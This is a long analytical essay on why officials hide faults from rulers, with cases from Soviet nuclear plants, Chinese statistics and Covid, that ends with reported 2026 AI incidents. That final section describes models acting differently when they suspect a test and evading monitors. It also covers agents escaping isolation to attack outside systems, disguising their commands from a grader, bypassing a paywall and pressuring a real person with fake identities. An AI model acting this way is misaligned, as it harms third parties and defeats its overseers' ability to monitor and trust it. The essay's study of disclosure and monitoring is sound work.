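Conditions in aviation favour honesty. A crashed airliner is hard to hide, officials and foreigners are among the passengers, and under an international convention the country that built the aircraft may take part in the investigation. But three years after a China Eastern Boeing 737 dived into a hillside in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, the regulator had still not published a final report. American press reports had suggested that someone in the cockpit crashed the plane deliberately. Accident investigation works well for mechanical faults and pilot errors, but less well when the findings may embarrass the state.

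Some programmes have also fixed faults in complete secrecy. After its two accidents in 1963, Tomsk-7 replaced nearly all the vessels in one plant with narrow ones by September 1964, and its only later criticality accident involved solid metal. In the 1960s American weapons scientists discovered that corrosion in a safety device would stop many of the warheads on Polaris submarines from exploding. They repaired or replaced the warheads, and the public heard about the fault years later. In both cases the people who found the fault could reach those who controlled the money, and the fault threatened the programme's own goals.

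### The accidents missing from the list

These cases are a biased sample, because they are all secrets that came out. When a hidden fault leads to a disaster, investigators, emigrants and journalists dig up the earlier warnings, but nobody looks into the faults that engineers quietly repair.

The effect can be large. Suppose a state hides 100 faults, and 10 of them lead to another accident. Outsiders eventually hear of half of those 10, but of only one in 20 of the other 90. They will know of about five hidden faults that led to another accident and four or five that did not. Hidden faults will seem to lead to another accident about half the time, when the true rate is one in ten. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

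Events at Tomsk-7 on 14 July 1961 show how an accident could go unrecorded. At 4.45 in the morning a radiation alarm sounded in a uranium enrichment plant. An officer searched the room, could not find the source, saw the radiation falling and let work resume. At 7.30 an operator switched on a vacuum pump, and a much larger chain reaction in its oil gave him a dose of about two grays. Investigators realised only then that a chain reaction had also caused the earlier alarm. If the pump had stayed off, the 4.45 accident would probably not be on any list of accidents.

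The opposite bias is also possible, because hidden accidents may have led to later ones without anybody making the connection. This applies especially to China and North Korea, whose archives have never opened as the Soviet ones partly did. The most reliable evidence comes from events that are hard to hide, such as airliner crashes. They show that an industry can learn from accidents even when the rest of the state is secretive, if its regulator has data that the people it regulates cannot easily falsify.

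## Why do officials hide bad news from their rulers?

The engineer who changed the log at Mayak in 1960 and the Chinese pilots who falsified their flying records were hiding things from people who could punish them. Economists and political scientists can explain such behaviour by assuming that officials compare the harm they would suffer for being honest with the harm they would probably suffer for lying. This explanation does not require officials in authoritarian states to be unusually dishonest.

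### The price of a report

An official who reports a fault usually pays for it straight away, with a reprimand, a missed production target or a lost promotion. Hiding the fault costs nothing unless somebody discovers it, but the penalty is then heavier. An official who cares only about avoiding punishment will report the fault when

penalty for reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for hiding

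If the penalty is 10 for reporting bad news and 30 for being caught hiding it, an official does better by reporting only when the chance of discovery is above one in three. If the chance is one in five, the expected penalty for hiding is 6, so the official keeps quiet.

Harsher punishment for hiding bad news encourages reporting only if the punishment for reporting doesn't rise in proportion. Suppose a manager faces a penalty of 10 for reporting a fault and 30 for being caught hiding it. He is better off reporting if the chance of discovery is above one in three. Raising the penalty for hiding to 100 lowers that threshold to one in ten. But rulers who punish liars harshly tend to punish the bearers of bad news harshly too, and if both penalties triple, the threshold stays at one in three. Rulers are also limited in what they can threaten, since a manager who expects prison for admitting a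 fault cannot expect much worse for hiding it. If the penalties are 80 for reporting and 100 for hiding, he is better off reporting only if the chance of discovery is above four in five.

Moscow would almost certainly have found out about the 1957 explosion at Mayak, because it irradiated thousands of soldiers and made part of the site unusable. Officials there were therefore better off reporting it, as long as the penalty for hiding it was even slightly heavier. The same was true of the reactor breakdown in 1949, because Stalin would soon have noticed that the plutonium had stopped coming.

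The failed cooling circuit in tank 14 was much easier to hide. Nobody could enter the vault, and some instruments had failed. Moscow could learn of the fault only from an inspection or an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an accident was 5 per cent and the chance that an inspector would find the fault was 10 per cent. The chance of discovery was then 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or about 15 per cent. If the penalty was 10 for reporting the fault and 30 for being caught hiding it, a manager would keep quiet unless the chance of discovery exceeded one in three. Inspectors would have to find the fault about 30 per cent of the time to raise it that high.

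There is no evidence that anyone at Mayak reasoned like this, and the specialists seem to have believed their calculation that the tank was safe. But that belief would have made silence look even safer, because the calculation put the chance of an accident near zero. It would also have given the managers little reason to pay for an experiment that might prove the calculation wrong.

The inequality leaves out conscience, professional pride and the fear of dying in an explosion. Some people report bad news even when it is against their interests, like the engineer at Tomsk-7 who wrote to Brezhnev. A ruler can also reward or protect people who bring bad news, as American aviation does by sparing pilots some penalties if they report their own mistakes. If officials lose nothing by reporting, even a small chance that the problem will be discovered is enough to make reporting the better choice.

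### A warning on its way up

A warning usually has to pass through several people before it reaches anyone who can act on it. China's government, for example, has five levels: the centre, provinces, prefectures, counties and townships. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) explains that reports normally move up one level at a time.

In a made-up example, an engineer's warning must pass through five managers, and each of them passes it on 80 per cent of the time. The chance that it reaches the top is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so about two warnings in three are lost even though each manager is fairly reliable. For nine in ten to arrive, each manager would have to pass on about 98 per cent.

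The five managers can hold back or weaken the engineer's warning without lying. One may think the engineer is exaggerating, another may want to fix the problem first, and a third may be waiting for a better moment. Managers who do pass the warning on may soften it, so that "the tank may explode" becomes "the tank needs maintenance".

Suppose the engineer can also write directly to the ruler, and does so half the time. Even if the managers behave as before, the chance that the ruler hears about the fault rises to 1 − 0.67 × 0.5, or about 66 per cent. But the managers would probably pass on more warnings, because each now knows that the ruler has an even chance of hearing anyway, well above the one-in-three threshold. If each manager then passes on 95 per cent of warnings, about 77 per cent arrive by the ordinary route and 89 per cent by at least one of the two routes. A direct channel can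 therefore make managers more honest even if engineers use it only occasionally.

A direct channel to the ruler works only if engineers dare to write, and few will if their rulers punish the first to try, as happened at Tomsk-7. It also brings the ruler complaints that a competent manager would rightly have thrown away, and he may miss a warning about a waste tank among a thousand other letters.

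Officials of the Qing dynasty, which ruled China until 1912, could send the emperor reports called memorials, and some could send them sealed, bypassing the ordinary bureaucracy. In *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing*, Miao, Noe and Yan (2025) use these memorials to study whistleblowing, which they consider essential where outsiders cannot monitor an organisation.

### The dictator's dilemma

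*The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) argues that the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, and the less he knows, the more reason he has to feel insecure. It begins with the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him all their prizes for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. He could not tell whether an audience admired him or feared him.

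*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives a modern example. In late 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to condemn unrest in another city. The crowd, which party officials had gathered, jeered him, and a recording shows his shock. He and his wife were dead within four days.

Gehlbach and colleagues turn the dilemma into a model. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor his opponents know which. They see only whether people publicly support him. If he is popular, people always do. If he is unpopular, they may pretend, and they pretend more often when the regime is more repressive. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a ruler with visible support is really popular is

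p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

where p is the chance that he was popular to begin with and q is the chance that people pretend. Take p as 30 per cent. In a mild regime, where an unhappy public pretends only 20 per cent of the time, cheering crowds raise the chance that he is popular to 68 per cent. Where it pretends 90 per cent of the time, they raise it only to 32 per cent, and he has learned almost nothing.

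The ruler then has to decide whether to send out the security forces. If he does, the crackdown may be unnecessary, and if he does not, he may be overthrown. In a mild regime, he can believe the cheers, and so can his opponents, who leave him alone. In a moderately repressive regime, he may gamble that the support is real, as Ceauşescu did, and lose power. In a very repressive regime, he does not believe the cheers, but he has a large security force, so he uses it and survives.

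So a ruler can be badly informed and still quite secure, which Wintrobe's version of the dilemma would not predict. The model is about loyalty, however, and extending it to technical faults changes the result. A ruler can break up a crowd without knowing whether it is hostile, because force works either way, but force cannot cool a tank of drying nitrate. To prevent an explosion, somebody with authority has to know which tank has lost its cooling. A regime that has learned to do without honest opinions may therefore be more exposed to accidents than to revolts.

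Besides fear, incompetence can keep bad news from rulers. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators end up in an informational vacuum "almost as a rule", surrounded by subordinates who are loyal but incompetent. Rulers may pass over competent deputies because they can be rivals, but incompetent ones may not recognise bad news. The Soviet atomic project avoided much of this problem because Stalin needed physicists who could build a bomb. Kurchatov and Khariton understood their work very well and could discuss it with the country's leaders. The leaders therefore had good information about the bomb, but much less about the separation plant's waste vaults.

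### Letting newspapers watch the officials

One answer to the dilemma is to let the press watch the officials. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) argues that all dictators dislike a free press, but many allow a partly free one because newspapers expose lazy and corrupt officials, which helps a dictator who needs the economy to work. A dictator with oil income needs good officials less, so he has less to lose by silencing the press. The paper also finds that larger oil reserves went with less media freedom within countries over time, especially in undemocratic ones.

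A free press also shows unhappy citizens how many others are unhappy, which may lead them to rise up together. *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2014) models a government that wants the information a free press provides without the uprising. The government lets journalists investigate lower officials but not national leaders, and it allows more reporting when the country is calm and less when tension is high. The model helps explain why Chinese newspapers could expose a corrupt county chief one month and not the next.

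Under this solution, the government cuts off this source of information just when its officials have the most to hide, because tension is high when many things are going wrong. Lorentzen also finds that a government may respond to information it cannot control, such as posts on the internet, by restricting the press further.

A government may also tolerate some independent news because it keeps people obedient, whether or not anyone in power reads it. *Segment and Rule* (Heo and Zerbini, 2026) models a government that chooses how difficult or expensive it is for people to get past its internet censorship, for example by buying software. If this is easy and cheap, the regime's opponents read independent news and obey when that news is good, while its supporters stay with state propaganda and obey anyway. In the model, this wins more obedience than complete censorship can.

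None of this helped at Mayak, which no Soviet newspaper could investigate. In a secret programme, the ruler has to rely on inspectors, secret police and the officials themselves.

### Deaths just under the ceiling

Lies are hard to measure because successful ones go undetected. Researchers have made the most progress in China, where the government judges officials by numerical targets. An official who would otherwise miss a target has a reason to change the figure by just enough to meet it, and researchers can look for signs of this.

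In 2004 the Chinese government began setting each province yearly ceilings on deaths from different kinds of accident. Officials whose provinces exceeded a ceiling were less likely to be promoted. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the deaths each province reported with its ceilings. In every category of accident, reported totals often fell just below the ceiling and seldom just above it.

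Greater safety could lower the totals, but it could not easily produce such a sharp break at the limit, because no governor can control accidents precisely enough to end the year just below it. Fisman and Wang treat the break as a sign of manipulation. They also found that deaths fell further in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives. This may mean that the policy saved lives, or that officials at both levels were adjusting the figures. Reported deaths alone are not enough to tell which.

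*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) applied a similar test to air pollution. The government scored cities partly by their number of "blue-sky days", on which a pollution index was at or below 100. From 2006 to 2010 a city received 20 points if more than 85 per cent of its days qualified, none if fewer than 30 per cent did, and a proportional score in between. Each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point, so officials had a small incentive, many times a year, to understate an index that was just above 100.

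Ghanem and Zhang examined confidential daily data from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. They looked at PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, which were the main reason cities missed blue-sky days. If nobody tampers with the readings, days just below the blue-sky cutoff should be about as common as days just above it. In about half of the cities, the frequency of days changed suddenly at the cutoff. Ghanem and Zhang found no such break for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day qualified.

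A city could also reach the target honestly by closing factories or banning cars for a day. That would put more days on the clean side of the line, but officials cannot control the air precisely enough to cause a sudden break there. The suspicious readings were also more common on clear days with little wind. Pollution does not blow away on a still day, and residents are less likely to doubt a good figure when they can see a long way. Ghanem and Zhang call their findings only "suggestive", because they had no independent measurements to compare with the official ones.

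### The complaints that stayed in the prefecture

Pan and Chen could compare what officials knew with what they chose to pass on. They used emails leaked in December 2014 from the Communist Party's propaganda department in a prefecture in south central China, which they call J. Prefecture. The department's duties included collecting online complaints and reporting them to the province. Its emails contained both its own list of the complaints it considered important and the reports it sent up. From January to November 2014 the department listed 1,412 complaints and sent up 590, or 42 per cent.

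| Whom the complaint accused | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties where prefecture leaders were born or had worked | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| No government wrongdoing | 1,011 | 434 | 43% |

Officials passed on two complaints about one county, that a former party secretary had illegally sold village land and that a police chief had tortured people into confessing. They withheld two similar ones from another county, about misused insurance fees and a beating by city management officers. Pan and Chen found that complaints about the prefecture's own wrongdoing were 21 percentage points less likely to be reported to superiors, after controlling for factors such as the importance of the issue, the number of people it affected and whether the province was responsible for it.

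The department had sent many complaints and falsified none of them, so a superior counting reports would have found it diligent. Omission is safer than forgery because it lowers two terms in the inequality, the chance of discovery and the penalty for hiding.

Most of the complaints were still on public websites that J. Prefecture could not censor. Provincial officials could have read them there, but they would have needed the staff and the motive to look. The people who did look worked for the prefecture's propaganda department, and the leaders they were supposed to watch appointed its head. By the end of 2016, none of those leaders had been caught up in the national campaign against corruption.

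The study covers a single prefecture, and phone calls or other offices may have told the province what the emails left out. But J. Prefecture does not seem unusual. Pan and Chen found that in 45 of 54 randomly chosen prefectures, as in J. Prefecture, ambitious leaders served under provincial leaders who had already reached the highest rank they could expect. They also cite research on the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward of 1958. It found that provincial leaders with stronger hopes of promotion were more likely to falsify grain figures, which raised death rates in the famine.

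### Taking the readings out of officials' hands

The Chinese government found a way to get honest pollution figures by connecting monitoring stations directly to Beijing from 2012. It had a reason to want them, because many Chinese people had stopped believing the official figures. Since 2008 the American embassy in Beijing had been posting its own hourly readings online, and they were usually worse than the government's. RT Magazine's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* describes a later study that found significant differences between American and official monitors in five cities.

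Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used this change as an experiment. They studied 654 stations in 123 cities and found the exact day each city switched. Before the switch, local environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them on unchecked. Afterwards, the central government and the public received them in real time. The PM10 instruments stayed the same, so any sudden change in the readings had to come from how people handled the data.

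Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre. The average after the switch was about 100, so the old reports had left out roughly a third of the pollution. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump on the same dates, so the air itself had not changed. Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the effect separately in 74 cities, and the rise was statistically significant in 33 of them. Poorer and more polluted cities had hidden more.

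Cities could switch before the government's deadline, and a dishonest one might have done so in a season when the air was getting cleaner, to disguise the jump. Greenstone and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at cities that waited until the deadline. The false figures had probably misled the public too. Greenstone, He and colleagues report that after the switch, online searches for face masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 20 per cent, though the government was also publicising the dangers of pollution at the time.

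Automated air monitoring raised the chance of discovery and took away most opportunities to hide anything, because readings now reached Beijing before local officials saw them. The system also raised an alert when neighbouring stations' readings disagreed. But officials could still interfere with the air around the instruments. In October 2016 police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air monitors, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). The same article describes consultants who specialised in faking companies' emissions data. Falsification can also move elsewhere. *E vs G*, a 2025 conference paper, links the new monitoring system to companies manipulating their reported earnings.

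The method suits air pollution because everyone agrees on what to measure. If the thermometers in Mayak's waste tanks had worked, their readings could have gone straight to an office in Moscow, but no instrument could have measured the quality of a calculation.

### From SARS to Wuhan

China built a similar system for infectious diseases, and it failed when it was needed most. China built it in response to SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease that appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. Officials there concealed the disease from the public, and secrecy slowed even the government's own doctors. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang found that an expert report marked "top secret" reached the provincial health office in January 2003 and lay unopened for three days because nobody with clearance to open it was there.

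The World Health Organization heard only in February about the SARS outbreak, which went on to kill 774 people worldwide. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's army hospitals were treating many more patients than the health ministry admitted. Those hospitals did not report to the ministry, so some of the concealment was by one part of the state from another. On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor, and the official number of cases in the city rose from 37 to 339.

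In 2004 the government introduced an online system that let hospitals report cases directly to the national disease-control centre. This corresponds to the direct channel in the toy example. Officials announced that the average report now took hours instead of days. In 2019 the centre's director, George Gao, said he was confident that nothing like SARS would happen again.

That December, patients with an unexplained pneumonia began arriving at hospitals in Wuhan. On 27 December a doctor, Zhang Jixian, told her hospital that she suspected a new infectious disease, and the hospital told the district authorities. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals had not entered such cases in the national system, because local health officials wanted the reports to come to them first. Gao learned of the outbreak on 30 December, when somebody leaked two internal notices from the city's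 health commission onto the internet. He had a team in Wuhan the next day.

The system let hospitals report without going through the intermediate levels of government, but city officials still appointed the hospitals' directors and funded the hospitals. Similarly, J. Prefecture's leaders appointed their own monitors. Police reprimanded the eye doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues in a private chat, which made reporting riskier for everyone else.

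Local concealment continued after Beijing's experts arrived. Members of a later team told Chinese journalists that nobody in Wuhan had mentioned infected medical staff, the clearest sign that the disease was passing between people. From 11 to 16 January, while the province held its annual political meeting, the city's official count stayed at 41 cases. A narrow case definition and a shortage of tests also kept the number down, so it is hard to say how much of the undercount was deliberate.

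The central government then withheld information too. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a closed meeting that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, as the Associated Press later reported from internal documents. The public learned on 20 January that the disease spread between people, and Wuhan locked down three days later. In a modelling study in *Nature*, Shengjie Lai and colleagues (2020) estimated that acting a week earlier would have cut China's cases by the end of February by 66 per cent, and acting three weeks earlier by 95 per cent.

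The new reporting system may still have helped. About 12 weeks passed between the first SARS case and China's report to the World Health Organization, compared with about four between the first known cases in Wuhan and the first public notice. Scientists also identified the virus within days. But they had better tools than in 2003, and a leak raised the alarm when the reporting system should have. Wuhan's doctors also faced real uncertainty, since any country might take a week or two to recognise a new disease in flu season.

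In February 2020, the Chinese Communist Party punished the hiding of the Covid-19 outbreak by dismissing the heads of Hubei province and Wuhan. But the officials who hid it could reasonably have expected it to fade, as most clusters of pneumonia do. They judged their chance of being discovered from earlier outbreaks that had never become widely known.

### Do officials in democracies report honestly?

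Officials in democracies also change figures when their careers depend on them. Ghanem and Zhang compare their test with research on American schools, which face similar thresholds. In New York state, teachers used to mark their own pupils' school-leaving exams. Thomas Dee and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), found far more scores just above the pass mark than expected and estimated that teachers had raised about 40 per cent of those near it. The excess disappeared after the state changed the marking rules. Some of these teachers probably wanted to help pupils who had narrowly failed, a motive that Chinese pollution officials lacked.

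A closer parallel is the American health service for veterans, where managers earned bonuses partly for short waiting times. In 2014 government inspectors found that 226 patients they reviewed at the Phoenix hospital had waited an average of 115 days for a first appointment, while the hospital had reported 24 days. About 1,700 other veterans were waiting without being on the official list. The distortion was larger than the one Greenstone and colleagues found in Chinese air readings.

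It came out because a doctor, Sam Foote, complained to the inspectors and, when little happened, went to Congress and the press after he retired. The secretary for veterans' affairs resigned about five weeks after the story reached national television. Foote had no fear of arrest, and he could take his accusation to several people who did not work for the hospital's managers. In J. Prefecture, Pan and Chen found no punishments resulting from 78 complaints against the government.

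American monitoring of air pollution has gaps too. Many stations measure particles only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. Eric Zou used satellite data to check the other days and found that the air was 1.6 per cent cleaner on monitored days (*Unwatched Pollution*, 2021). The readings were accurate but unrepresentative, and the effect was small.

These cases do not show which kind of government misreports more, because researchers choose them for being striking. Luis Martínez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) compares many countries' reported economic growth with the growth in their night-time light seen from satellites, which rises with economic activity and which governments cannot easily falsify. For the same growth in light, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate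 growth by about 35 per cent, reporting 4 per cent when the true rate is 3. His figure combines lies that rulers tell the world with lies that officials tell their rulers, and satellites can check an economy much more easily than a waste tank.

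## How does evidence of dangerous AI behaviour come to light today?

Most evidence of dangerous AI behaviour starts as text on a developer's own computers, and satellites cannot show what a model did in a test. Outsiders learn of this evidence if the developer publishes it, a victim notices something, an employee talks or a law requires a report.

### What the evidence consists of

Much of the evidence comes from tests before release. A developer or an outside evaluator gives the model a task and looks for lying, cheating or attempts to leave the sandbox, the closed computing environment it runs in. When a model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools, the developer also has logs of its commands. These usually include the chain of thought, the text the model writes as it works through a problem. Nobody could read all of this, so developers use other models to monitor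 the logs.

Ordinary security alarms can also reveal dangerous behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, once gave a model a hacking task that a mistake had made impossible. UK AISI reports that the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off an alert.

Other evidence comes from everyday use. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, confirmed an Axios report that Claude had, without being asked, bypassed a paywall to fetch vote counts from Georgia during a statistics project. Employees may also know things that no log records, such as a manager explaining away a bad result or cutting a test short.

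### Why it is hard to interpret

Models increasingly write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in one set of tests.

An example with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would misbehave in 80 per cent of tests. One clean test then lowers the chance of danger to 17 per cent. But suppose a dangerous model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one 96 per cent of the time. It then misbehaves in only 3.2 per cent of tests, and a clean result lowers the chance of danger only to 49 per cent. If its suspicion lapses at random, 100 tests would have a 96 per cent chance of catching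 it at least once. Assuming that suspicion always leads to good behaviour is close to the worst case, since a model can mention the possibility of a test and act no differently.

Models' written reasoning is also becoming less useful for detecting dangerous behaviour. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises the institute's figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model in the tests. A monitor that relies on the chain of thought may have nothing to read when a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning.

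The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. But it refused the task in 64 per cent of runs, so about 16 per cent of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The model's safeguards were switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. These tests measure what a model can do when told to, and give little evidence of how often it would try unprompted. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the figures, that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

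### The break-ins of summer 2026

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test with tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and on 11 July some began attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 eventually joined in.

Hugging Face traced the intrusion and published an account in mid-July, according to Beardslee in *Episode II*. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face therefore went public within about a week of the attack, and OpenAI within ten days. OpenAI might have come forward even if Hugging Face had not, but by then the attack was already public.

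The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. METR is a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts.

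OpenAI also restricted the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents in training and a later one in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. It could redact anything not already public, and it let the investigators quote only 30 extracts word for word from the agents' reasoning. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced its judgement calls during drafting and editing.

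Some of the records were unreliable. The agents believed that an automatic grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents disguised some of the commands they ran, always on a small scale. At Mayak in 1960, investigators could check the falsified log against the plutonium. Investigators of an AI incident have to look for a second record that the agent could not access.

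Anthropic's cases came to light differently, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own tests, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company began going through 141,006 runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. It contacted the organisations on 27 July and published the report on 30 July.

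The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had detected anything. If OpenAI had kept quiet, all three might well have stayed hidden, even though nobody meant to conceal them. Staff at Soviet plants who never heard of accidents elsewhere had no comparable reason to check their own tanks.

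Anthropic promised to publish one lightly edited transcript and withheld the others to protect the victims. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found that its first search had missed a set of tests with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

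Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. By September it judged that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Claude Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the monitor accepted the claim that the surroundings were simulated. Tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

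The first explanation was the more comfortable one for Anthropic, much as a manufacturing defect was the more comfortable explanation of the Leningrad reactor accident. Anthropic publicly corrected its version within six weeks. It also commissioned METR to investigate, gave it access to its transcripts and allowed staff to share confidential information. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an investigation needs to examine, among other things, whether the agent deceived people, what in its training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

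UK AISI, a government tester, also had an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The model used fake identities to pressure one of its targets, a real software maintainer. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, and UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. So a state body can publish its own failure, though UK AISI tests other organisations' models and has no product or weapon to protect.

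After Anthropic urged other laboratories to check their tests, Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. CNN reported Meta's confirmation in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

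Companies that disclose incidents risk being sued. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company's safeguards were inadequate. Such suits are meant to punish weak safeguards, but they also give a company a reason to keep quiet about an incident nobody else has noticed.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has also reviewed developers in calmer circumstances, on varying terms. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes a study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had to approve the release of any non-public evidence but had no editorial control over METR's findings. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it neither did so nor redacted anything.

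METR had its deepest access from 12 August to 29 October, when its staff worked at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for disclosure because a model that helps to build its successor shortens the time in which anyone can act on a warning. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff and 15 interviews. The METR staff saw internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

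METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

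Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Hanford's managers had a similar worry about publishing their contamination figures. METR could at least say where a redaction affected its conclusions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a view.

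*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

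The gap is small, and the public wording was not false. But the company's concern was meant to rise at roughly a factor of two, and the public wording left out the doubt about which side of that line Anthropic was on. Managers soften warnings in a similar way as they pass them up a hierarchy. This softening came to light because someone outside the company had read both versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

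Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. METR had already criticised the company in May, when METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic gave METR access again despite both criticisms, although METR acknowledges that it could lose access if it complains about redactions.

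Congress could go further than an invited guest by subpoenaing Anthropic for the full report, as Mowshowitz (2026) proposes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In June 2026, an order from the executive branch set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. By early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). The public therefore cannot tell what officials test for, or what they would do with a bad result.

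### What the law requires

Western laws on reporting AI incidents are new, and the strictest American ones had not taken effect by December 2026. China's nearest equivalents are older and require faster reporting, but they serve a different purpose.

| Rule | In force | What sets off a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | "Critical safety incident" with an advanced model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services |
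| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State government |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Serious incident with one of the most capable general models | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | EU AI Office |
| China, software flaw rules | September 2021 | Flaw in a company's own product | 2 days | Industry ministry |
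| China, network incident rules | November 2025 | Security incident above a set size | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Cyberspace authorities, and police in the gravest cases |

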